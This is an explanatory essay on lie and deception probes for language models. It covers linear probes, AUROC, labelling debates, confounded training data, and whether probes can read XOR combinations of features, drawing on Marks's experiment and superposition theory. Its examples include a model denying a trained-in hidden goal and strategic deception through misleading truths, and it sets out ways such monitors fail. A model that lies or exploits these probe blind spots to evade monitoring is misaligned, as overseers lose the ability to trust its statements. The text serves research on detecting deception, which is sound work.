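# Feature combinations and the reliability of lie and deception probes

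## What is a lie or deception probe, and what is a combination of features?

A deception probe is a small classifier that scores how deceptive a language model's response is, using the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Closely related classifiers score whether a statement is true, or whether a model's answer is a lie. Researchers build probes partly because the wording of an answer may not reveal a lie, and partly because probes need little extra computation. They reuse numbers the model has already computed, while the usual alternative has a second language model read the whole transcript. Early results looked good. According to figures quoted in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 ranked a deceptive response above an honest one in 96 to 99.9 percent of random pairs when tested on strategic deception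 outside their training data.

The reliability of such a score depends on what the classifier has learned to detect. The numbers inside a model represent many properties of a text at once, along with combinations of those properties, and a classifier may learn to detect any property or combination that happens to fit its training examples.

### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes each layer as computing an update and adding it to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the updates from all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention modules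 bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation, written h. Because of attention, the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

Suppose the aim is a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong pairs. They ran each sentence through a Llama 2 model and saved the activation at the closing punctuation mark. Each sentence gave them one vector and one label. A linear probe then scores a vector by a weighted sum:

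s = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entries of h after each is multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training the probe means choosing w and b, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

There are two common ways to choose w and b. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The other method needs no fitting. It sets w to the difference between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones, and can then set b so that s = 0 halfway between the two averages.

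Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different weights on the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth and an unrelated feature lie along partly overlapping directions in activation space. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature's effect, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. The two kinds of probe classified about equally well in their experiments, but the example shows that a probe's weights can depend on what else varies in the training data as well as on the labeled property.

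A response has many tokens, each with its own activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use a typical method. They train the probe on the activations of individual response tokens, then score a response by averaging the activations over all its tokens. They flag the response if the probability exceeds 0.5, which is the same as s > 0. A developer can raise this threshold to get fewer alarms, but the probe will then miss more deception.

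### Reading the results

The false positive rate is the share of honest responses that the probe flags. Suppose a probe scores two deceptive responses 5 and 2, and two honest ones 3 and 1. With a threshold of 2.5, it catches one deceptive response, misses the other, and flags one of the two honest responses, so the false positive rate is 50 percent. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the false positive rate to 0 percent, but the probe still misses the same deceptive response.

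Most papers on probes report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. It does not depend on a threshold. The example has four such pairs, and the deceptive response scores higher in three of them (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every deceptive response scores below every honest one. An AUROC near 0 is a strange result, because the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but with the wrong sign for this test.

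The false positive rate can also change while the AUROC stays the same. If every score rises by the same amount in a new setting, the ranking does not change, but a threshold chosen earlier may now flag nearly everything.

### Truth, lies and deception

A truth probe's labels are the easiest to assign because a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true regardless of who says it or whether the model has said it.

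For a lie probe, a statement's label depends on which model made it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) target "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model making them believes to be false. In their example, two models deny having a certain hidden goal, but researchers had trained that goal into only one of them, so the denial is a lie from that model and an honest answer from the other. An honest mistake is false but isn't a lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a knowing falsehood can turn out to be true if the model was wrong about the facts.

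All this needs some notion of what a model believes, and researchers differ on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of the following as evidence:

- The conversation itself clearly establishes the fact, for instance through the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact once the researchers remove whatever pressure it was under to deny it.
- The model could not have done well in training without taking the fact to be true.

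von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead sample five answers from the model under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, and treat a consistent answer as the model's default belief. On their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. They chose this for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are less sure that such cases should count. They compare the model to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. Two careful groups could therefore label the same transcript differently before anyone has trained a probe.

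Deception is a different target. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, which doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. He had also had personal accounts in Switzerland, but his reply left the examiner to conclude that he had not.

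To see whether truth probes catch this sort of thing, Berger wrote 97 questions with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading true answer to each. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Berger trained truth probes for three small open models on single statements, and then ran the prepared answers through the models. The probes flagged these shares of each kind of answer:

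| Model | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 47% | 18% |

Berger's main point is that the probes missed roughly half of the misleading truths. But the probes also flagged misleading truths at least twice as often as honest answers. Both kinds of answer are true, so a probe that responded to truth alone should flag them equally rarely. The scores therefore seem to reflect something besides truth. The evidence is modest, since the Mistral probe classified only 66 percent of its own test statements correctly, and the models did not generate the answers themselves. When Berger retrained the probes on statements that followed a question, as in a dialogue, they flagged more of the misleading truths (64 to 83 percent) and fewer of the honest answers (5 to 19 percent).

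A lie probe might still be able to catch deception. Smith and colleagues suggested asking the model follow-up questions and running the probe on its replies. If someone had asked Mr Bronston directly whether he personally had ever held a Swiss account, he would have had to admit it or lie. This seems right, but the method depends on someone thinking of the question.

A probe's name also doesn't always tell you what it was trained to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight linear probes from earlier work and found that they differed most in their training data. Some that their developers presented as deception probes were in effect trained as lie detectors.

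### Two features on a square

A feature, in what follows, is a yes-or-no property of the input or of the model's state, such as "the statement is true" or "the statement contains a negation". Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two features then allow four cases, which sit at the corners of a square:

| | Not true (x₁ = 0) | True (x₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Negated (x₂ = 1)** | Tokyo is not in Japan | Chicago is not in Canada |
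| **Not negated (x₂ = 0)** | Chicago is in Canada | Tokyo is in Japan |

A Boolean combination is a yes-or-no property computed from these two. "True AND negated" picks out the top right corner. "True OR negated" picks out everything except the bottom left. XOR (exclusive or) is yes when exactly one of the features is yes, so it picks out the top left and the bottom right.

Here, XOR picks out the two sentences about Tokyo and Japan, whose city and country belong together. Marks and Tegmark consider whether a model might represent a property much like this one, which they call "close association", alongside truth.

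A linear probe that uses only x₁ and x₂ divides the square with a straight line and classifies the points on one side as "yes". In the neural network textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) call two groups linearly separable if a straight line, or a flat plane in higher dimensions, can separate them. AND is linearly separable because the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 separates the top right corner from the other three. OR is also linearly separable, using the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5.

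For XOR no line works. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, proves this in two ways. By algebra, the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would have to meet four conditions:

- b < 0, for the corner where both features are 0
- w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, for the two corners where one feature is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for the corner where both are 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, but adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, the "yes" corners lie on one diagonal of the square and the "no" corners on the other. The diagonals cross in the middle, so a line separating the two groups would need to have the crossing point on both of its sides, which is impossible. The difference of means also fails because, if all four cases are equally common, both groups average out to the centre of the square and w is zero. XOR and its opposite are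 the only two of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two features that a line cannot separate.

This holds in two dimensions, but an activation usually has thousands. Suppose the model's activations also contain a third coordinate, x₃, which is 1 only when both features are 1. This coordinate is the AND, or conjunction, of the two features. It lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, and XOR now equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, a weighted sum that a linear probe can read. Experiments on real models have found that linear probes can read many XORs, including some for which the model has no obvious use.

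Researchers call a property linearly decodable when a linear probe can read it with high accuracy from examples it was not trained on. Barez and colleagues stress that decodability shows only that the information is present, and the model's later layers may never use it.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

We can relabel the square so that x₁ is "the response is deceptive" and x₂ is "the system prompt gives the model a character to play". A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Suppose every deceptive example in the training data comes from a model playing a character, and every honest example comes from a model given no character. The data then cover only two of the square's four corners.

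Four of the 16 functions fit such data without error: "deceptive", "playing a character", the AND of the two, and the OR of the two. They disagree only on the empty corners. A probe that has learned AND will miss deception under a plain prompt. One that has learned OR will catch that deception but will also flag every honest answer given in character. A probe that has learned "playing a character" will make both mistakes.

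Several real training sets are like this. The system prompt alone predicts every label in the first version of von Klinski and colleagues' dataset, and they note that several earlier lie detection probes were trained on data with the same flaw. One of these probes was trained on true scientific facts, each of which appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction differed between the two groups.

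The number of candidate combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Three features allow 256 Boolean functions, and if the training data cover only two of the eight possible cases, 64 of those functions fit perfectly. Testing on fresh examples from the same source does not rule out any of the 64, because those examples cover the same two cases. If many of these combinations can be read from a model's activations, a probe's good accuracy is not enough to determine which one it reads.

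## Can a linear probe read almost any combination of features from a language model?

Suppose a model's activations encode a few features, each along its own direction, and nothing else. A linear probe can then read only those Boolean combinations that a flat cut can separate. For two features that means everything except XOR and its opposite. The share falls quickly as the number of features grows:

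| Features | Boolean functions | Linearly separable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

You can check the figure for three features by hand. The eight possible cases are the corners of a cube, and a function is separable when a flat cut separates its "yes" corners from its "no" corners. The "yes" side can contain no corners (1 way), one corner (8 ways), two corners joined by an edge (12), or three corners of one face (24), which makes 45 functions. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives another 45. When each side has four corners, the "yes" corners can be a whole face (6 ways) or a corner and its three neighbours (8), which adds 14. The total is 45 + 45 + 14 = 104.

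These counts assume that each case puts the activation at or near a single point. If the activations in a case are more spread out, a linear probe can fail to read even AND. For example, suppose two quantities each vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and a feature counts as present when its quantity is above 0.5. Then "both present" fills the top right quarter of a square, and no single straight line separates that quarter from the rest. A feature such as "contains the word *not*" probably fits the assumption better.

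A linear probe can read the missing functions if the activations spread into extra dimensions. With k features there are 2^k cases, each with its own average activation. The probe can read every function of the k features if these averages span 2^k − 1 dimensions and each activation stays close to the average for its case. Three features need seven dimensions and two features need three, which is why lifting one corner of the square was enough to make XOR readable.

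A large model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but that alone doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read any given combination of features. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) placed two features in a 64-dimensional space using a random linear map plus a constant shift. The four combinations of feature values still lay in a plane. A linear probe for XOR scored 50.1 percent, about chance, while a probe that could also multiply pairs of coordinates scored 100 percent. So if a linear probe can read an XOR from a real model, the model must have combined the two features nonlinearly somewhere.

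### Marks's experiment

In January 2024 Sam Marks, the first author of *The Geometry of Truth*, published a test on a real model. The test came out of a disagreement with Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper criticising an unsupervised method for finding truth probes. The DeepMind researchers had added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to a model's prompts, and the method had returned a probe for that word. Shah's explanation of this result required the activations to have a separate direction for the XOR of whether the prompt contained "banana" and whether it contained "true".

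Shah guessed that models often make XORs readable in this way, including some with no obvious use, though he did not expect this for every pair of features. Marks thought Shah's guess was wildly implausible and tried to refute it.

He started from 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and the 1,500 negations of those statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave every text three features:

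- has_alice: the text starts with "Alice:"
- has_not: the statement contains "not"
- label: the statement is true

"Alice: The city of Lima is not in Norway." has all three. Marks ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and saved the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, a vector of 5,120 numbers. He then trained probes by logistic regression on 80 percent of the texts and tested them on the other 20 percent. The held-out texts were essential because a linear probe can almost always separate 2,400 training vectors in 5,120 dimensions, however they are labeled, so perfect accuracy on the training set would be uninformative.

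The XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect on the held-out texts. One of these results is easy to accept, because the XOR of has_not and label is the "close association" property from the Tokyo and Chicago example, which a model can use to work out whether the statement is true.

The XOR of has_alice and has_not is a much stranger feature, true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. Marks chose the pair because it is hard to think of anything a model would do with their XOR.

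If the four combinations of two features are equally common and lie at the corners of a flat square in the model's activations, a linear probe for their XOR can be at most 75 percent accurate. A straight line can classify at most three of the corners correctly, which an OR probe does. Only accuracy above 75 percent is therefore evidence that the combinations are not arranged in a flat square. Marks's probes scored far above that.

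He also ran a stricter test. He subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the plain statements using their own average. The two groups then had the same average, so a linear probe could no longer distinguish negated statements from plain ones, but it could still read has_alice XOR has_not.

This is better evidence than the original score, because a probe can score 75 percent on a flat square before centring but can only guess afterwards. Centring moves the top edge of the square exactly onto the bottom edge, so each remaining point represents one "yes" case and one "no" case. A probe can still read the XOR after centring only if changing "Bob" to "Alice" shifts the activation differently in a negated statement than in a plain one.

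Marks tested whether an untrained network of the same size would give the same result by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight arrays. This preserves many of their statistics but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, since a given word still enters the network as the same vector every time. They could not read label, and the probe for has_alice XOR has_not did not exceed 75 percent accuracy. So the ability to read the XOR seems to depend on something the model acquires in training, even if only as a side effect.

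Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the statements. He also tried random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a probe could again read the XOR of the two added words. He concluded that Shah was right.

However, the XOR was much less salient than the features it combined. Marks used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. has_not appeared on the first direction and has_alice on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

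### Failed repeats and a flaw in the data split

Other researchers replied with their own results, some of them less favourable. One used a model internal to their organisation and 100,000 Amazon product reviews, again with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and for whether the review was positive each scored above 90 percent. The probe for the XOR of these two features reached at most 75 percent, depending on the layer, which is no better than an OR probe could do. The researcher described this as a low-confidence result, and the model, the texts and the second feature all differed from Marks's.

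Another reply was about Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for Marks's model. Pythia's developers released many snapshots from its training, so researchers can probe it at different stages. A probe for XOR exceeded 75 percent accuracy only in the last layer of one snapshot, taken after 16,000 training steps.

Readers also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 percent, which should not happen if the training and test texts are independent samples. The cause was probably the way Marks split a small, exactly balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones, the test set gets only the other two false ones. A probe that has learned "India means true" then does worse than chance.

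This flaw is real, but the argument doesn't depend on the suspect below-chance scores, and the flaw is unlikely to have produced the surprising XOR result. A statement and its negation always contained the same name, so they had opposite values of has_alice XOR has_not. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that had memorised the statement's content would tend to get the test case wrong. Marks later repeated the probing with 10,000 texts to check the scores far below 50 percent.

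Lee and Kondor's tests on Pythia models add little to the evidence against Marks. They gave the models sentences such as "A is true. B is false." and found that a linear classifier could not read the XOR of the two truth values. But the classifier's only inputs were the output scores of separate probes for A, B and C, not the activations themselves. Those scores form the flat cube, where a linear classifier cannot read XOR whatever else the activations contain. In another test they combined scores from words in different sentences, which the model never processed together, so it could not have combined their features.

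The evidence suggests that linear probes can read several XORs of two features from at least one trained model, including some XORs with no apparent use. In other models the effect has been weak or absent. Marks's experiment used LLaMA-2-13B, which dates from 2023, and there seems to be no published repeat on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the result holds for current models.

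### Shattering dimensionality

Marks tested a handful of combinations he had picked himself. Neuroscientists have a measure called shattering dimensionality that covers many combinations at once. The experimenter records the activity of a set of neurons under every combination of some features, divides the conditions into two equal groups in every possible way, and trains a linear decoder for each division. The shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of these decoders.

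With three yes-or-no features there are eight conditions, again the corners of a cube. There are 70 ways to choose four corners out of eight. Choosing four corners gives the same division as choosing the other four, so there are 35 distinct splits. They include the following:

- 3 splits by a single feature
- 4 that separate a corner and its three neighbours from the rest
- 3 XORs of two features
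- 1 XOR of all three features
- 24 less regular splits

If the activity forms a three-dimensional cube, a linear decoder can separate only the first seven of these. If it can read all 35, the activity must span more than three dimensions.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) used this measure on two macaques. The animals saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). They got a reward for blue squares and green diamonds, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The shapes could also be wide or narrow, which didn't affect the reward. The researchers recorded 376 neurons during training, starting with the first session.

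At the start, decoders could read the colour, the shape and their XOR. As the animals learned the rule, the decoders' average accuracy over the 35 splits fell. They became worse at reading colour, shape and width, but not the XOR, which the animals now needed.

The early recordings resemble Marks's result because a combination was readable before the animals had learned what it was useful for. The later ones show that learning can also make a network's activity simpler, so more training may not always make more combinations readable. Recordings from monkeys are weak evidence about language models. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, a 2026 paper, applies related measures to language models, using eight conditions arranged in the same kind of cube. It measures whether a direction found under some conditions also works under others.

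A full table of the 35 accuracies for several pairs and triples of features in a current language model would be much more informative than another XOR experiment. Such a table is practical only for small numbers of features, since four features already give 6,435 balanced splits.

### More than two features

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They gave three open models, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, addition and multiplication problems with operands from 0 to 99, and looked for 108 concepts in the activations at the equals sign. These included the digits of the operands, the carries, the partial products, simple properties such as whether a number is even, and twenty joint concepts made from two or three of the others. They checked each concept at five layers of each model and could decode it in 1,445 of the 1,620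 cases, or 89 percent.

This is weaker evidence that a probe can read almost anything than it may seem. The 89 percent is a share of cases, so one concept can count up to fifteen times. A concept counts as "decodable" if the average activation differs between the concept's values by more than it does when the values are randomly reassigned, which is a much weaker requirement than high accuracy on held-out examples.

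Most of the concepts are also quantities that a person would use to solve the problem, or simple properties of the numbers, and they depend heavily on one another. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may succeed by reading the product of the ones digits. Kumar and colleagues found that 78 to 91 percent of concept pairs overlapped in the activations more than chance would predict. The study shows that a great deal of information about an arithmetic problem is present at the equals sign, but not that a probe could read an arbitrary combination of three unrelated features.

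In experiments on parity, however, probes could not always read the combination. The parity of a list of yes-or-no features is whether an odd number of them are "yes", which is the XOR of the list. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained Pythia models to follow a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects. Each rearrangement is odd or even, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parity of the final arrangement is the XOR of the parities of all the steps. Probes could read this final parity from intermediate layers in one group of trained models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the other group.

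*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in models that track sequences of two operations. Just before the final block, a linear regression explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in how many times each operation had occurred. But until the final layer, a linear probe could not predict better than chance whether each count was odd or even. A count determines whether it is odd or even, so the information was present, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. These models were trained on narrow tasks with long sequences, so the result is weak evidence about an XOR of three features in ordinary text. It does rule out the claim that every XOR of readable features is itself readable.

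A toy network in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) suggests how readability might decline between these extremes. It has 100 yes-or-no inputs, only three of them "yes" at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Newgas trained it to make the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs readable. With different readout weights, the same neurons also give any other function of two inputs, including XOR. Functions of three inputs are possible in principle, but the error grows quickly with the number of inputs the function combines. Shah had similarly guessed that in language models, XORs of many features would be far less readable than XORs of two.

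The length of the activation vector also sets a limit, because a linear probe on d numbers can split at most d + 1 points into two groups in every possible way. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so its limit is 5,121 points. Thirteen binary features have 8,192 possible combinations, so no training could make every Boolean function of them linearly readable from that activation.

The claim that a linear probe can read almost any combination of features is too strong in general. There is little direct evidence for it with three features, and it is false for long lists of features. Even for pairs, a result about one XOR does not necessarily hold for another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about single features, that finding one linearly represented does not justify assuming that another is. Still, a model with 1,000 readable features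 has 499,500 pairs of them, and if only one percent of those pairs had a readable XOR, a probe could pick up nearly 5,000 combinations that nobody had thought to label.

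## Why would a network make combinations readable that it never uses?

As with the square, the XOR of two features a and b becomes readable once their AND has a direction of its own, because a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b). Any other function f of the two features also becomes readable, because it equals

f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃(a AND b)

where c₀ = f(0, 0), c₁ = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), c₂ = f(0, 1) − f(0, 0), and c₃ is whatever makes f(1, 1) come out right. The puzzle is therefore why a network would give the AND of two unrelated features, such as "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*", a direction of its own.

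### Two meanings of "readable"

AND is linearly separable on the flat square but XOR is not, so separating AND can't be enough to make XOR separable. The best approximation to AND by a weighted sum of a and b is (a + b)/2 − 1/4. This gives −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 where AND is 0, 0, 0 and 1. A threshold of 1/2 classifies all four cases correctly, but every score is off by 1/4. If you replace AND with this score in the formula for XOR, a and b cancel and the result is 1/2 in every case.

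In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) name the two situations. A feature is weakly linearly represented if some weighted sum scores every "yes" example above every "no" example. It is ε-linearly represented if some weighted sum is within ε of 1 for every "yes" and within ε of 0 for every "no". If a, b and their AND are all ε-linearly represented, the formula gives XOR to within 4ε, so a threshold of 1/2 works whenever ε is at most 1/8.

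The stronger property also makes features easier for later layers to combine. Each neuron in these models adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias, then applies the ReLU function, which outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If features a and b are each exactly 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Small errors in a and b cause only small errors in the result.

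Weak representation does not guarantee this. Suppose a means "x₁ is positive" and b means "x₂ is positive", where x₁ and x₂ vary smoothly. Two activations on either side of a boundary can be almost identical, and a layer's output can change only at a limited rate, so no layer can score AND near 1 on one side and near 0 on the other. Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that no layer can make AND linearly separable here, which is wrong because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both are. But the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores shrinks to zero at the boundary, so any noise will cause mistakes.

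### Superposition and sparsity

Using one neuron for each AND would require a very large layer, because there are so many pairs. A smaller layer has to share its neurons between pairs. The theory of how it might do so grew out of work on superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described small networks that learned to store features this way, and proposed that networks can also compute in superposition.

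Superposition causes interference. A probe along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other feature that is "on" (equal to 1) at the time. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning only a few are on at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, put the typical interference at about √(k/d) when k features are on in d dimensions and their directions are random. With 20 features on in the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B, that is about 0.06, small compared with the signal of 1. With 2,000 on, it would be about 0.6, and many readings would be wrong. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question how many of a real model's features are sparse.

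Li and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions a linear probe with a threshold needs to read the AND of every pair directly from this kind of storage. If 20 out of a million features are on, their formulas give roughly 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on the threshold and how strictly one counts errors. Weakly represented ANDs may therefore be a by-product of superposition. But this storage is just a sum of feature directions, so the four combinations of any two features still form a flat figure, and a linear probe cannot read their XOR.

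### Every AND from shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues studied how few neurons a single layer needs to make the AND of every pair of features ε-linearly represented, if only a fixed small number of features are on at once. They call this task universal AND. Their construction works as follows:

1. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features. A feature belongs to a given neuron's subset with probability p, and its weight is then 1.
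2. Every neuron has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of its features that are on, minus 1, or 0 if none are on.
3. To read a AND b, the probe averages the neurons that take input from both a and b.

Suppose first that no other features are on. If a and b are both on, each of these neurons outputs 2 − 1 = 1. If only one is on, each outputs 0, and if neither is on, the ReLU turns −1 into 0. The average of their outputs is therefore exactly a AND b.

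Now suppose a third feature, c, is also on. A fraction p of the averaged neurons also take input from c, and each of those outputs 1 more than it would with only a and b on, so the average is about 1 + p. If a and c are on but b is off, the average is about p when it should be 0.

A small p keeps these errors small, but it also leaves fewer neurons that take input from both a and b. A layer of d neurons has about dp² of them, and there must be enough to average over. With p = 0.02 and 50,000 neurons, there are about 20 for each pair. A wider layer allows a smaller p, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, so halving it takes about four times as many neurons.

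For m features, the required width grows in proportion to log⁸m/ε², which is much smaller than the number of pairs only when m is very large. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features (with logarithms to base 2). A million features have about 500 billion pairs. If ε is 0.1, and we ignore the unknown constant in the formula, the construction needs 2.5 trillion neurons, or about five per pair. The result shows that sharing works in the limit of very large networks, but it doesn't establish what a layer of ordinary size can do.

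### Random weights are enough

Someone has to design the construction described so far. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable. This result is more relevant to combinations that a network never uses, because it doesn't require anyone to design the weights.

Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero and the biases are all zero. A probe can then read a AND b by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights from a and b have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

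If either feature is off, its weights have no effect on the outputs, so both groups of neurons have the same average output and the difference is about zero. If both are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the opposite-sign neurons. With no other features on, the same-sign neurons output on average about 0.80 times the standard deviation of the weights, and the opposite-sign neurons about 0.33 times. Rescaling the difference gives a AND b. The error again shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

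The ReLU is essential because without it, neurons with two negative weights would output large negative numbers, which would cancel the contribution of those with two positive weights. Hänni and colleagues extended the result to features that are already in superposition when they reach the layer, if the input vectors all have about the same length.

So a layer can make ANDs readable without having learned anything about them. Hänni and colleagues suggested that this could explain why Marks could read XORs from LLaMA-2-13B even when the model had no apparent use for them.

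### One set of neurons, any function

The toy network that Newgas trained to compute ANDs makes it easier to see how the same neurons can serve every function. After training, the weights into each neuron mostly took one of two values. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons then fall into four classes, according to whether each of the two weights is positive or negative. Newgas calculated their outputs using a bias of 0.05 and ignoring the other inputs:

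| a | b | P: both positive | Q: only a's positive | R: only b's positive | N: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two weighted sums of the columns give AND and XOR:

- a AND b = 4(P − Q − R + N)
- a XOR b = (20/3)(Q + R) − (40/3)N

In the second row, for example, the XOR formula gives (20/3) × 0.15 = 1. None of the four columns is a weighted sum of the others, so a suitable choice of weights can produce any four outputs. Without the ReLU, P + N would always equal Q + R, and the formula for AND would give 0 in every row.

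Other active inputs add noise to the table, but a probe can reduce it by averaging over many neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 560 in class P, 190 each in Q and R, and 60 in N. Sparsity still matters, because when ten or more of the 100 inputs were on at once, the trained networks began to use cruder solutions, such as approximating a AND b by 0.4(a + b), which doesn't help a probe read XOR.

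Newgas also fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the final readout. The readout weights showed a similar pattern, and the error was worse only by a constant factor, which agrees with the theorem about random layers. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a post about the same experiments, Newgas suggests how training could make combinations of unrelated features readable. Suppose a network needs ANDs within each of two separate groups of inputs. Averaging over more neurons reduces the error, so it may be efficient for both groups to use the whole layer. A probe could then read the AND of one input from each group, even though the network never needed it.

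The same arithmetic helps explain why long XORs are harder to read. For three features,

a XOR b XOR c = a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc

where ab is short for a AND b. If every term is off by up to ε, the total can be off by up to 13ε, compared with 4ε for two features. For five features the limit is 121ε. These are worst cases, but the probe also needs accurate readings of ANDs of three or more features, which are harder for a layer to provide.

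### A disputed toy model

It is less clear how often training leads a network to share neurons between computations in this way. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues presented a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. It received 100 inputs, each usually 0 and otherwise between −1 and 1, and had to output each positive input unchanged and 0 for the rest. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others has an average squared error of 0.083 (scaled for how rarely inputs are active), and theirs had a lower error.

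Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident of the network's architecture, which in effect added a small random mixture of the other inputs to each correct answer. The network did better by fitting that mixture. When they removed the mixture, the improvement disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also removed the mixture, but they trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. This penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. The network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. It used five to seven neurons for each input, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve inputs. With the ordinary squared error, it still learned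 half the inputs and ignored the others.

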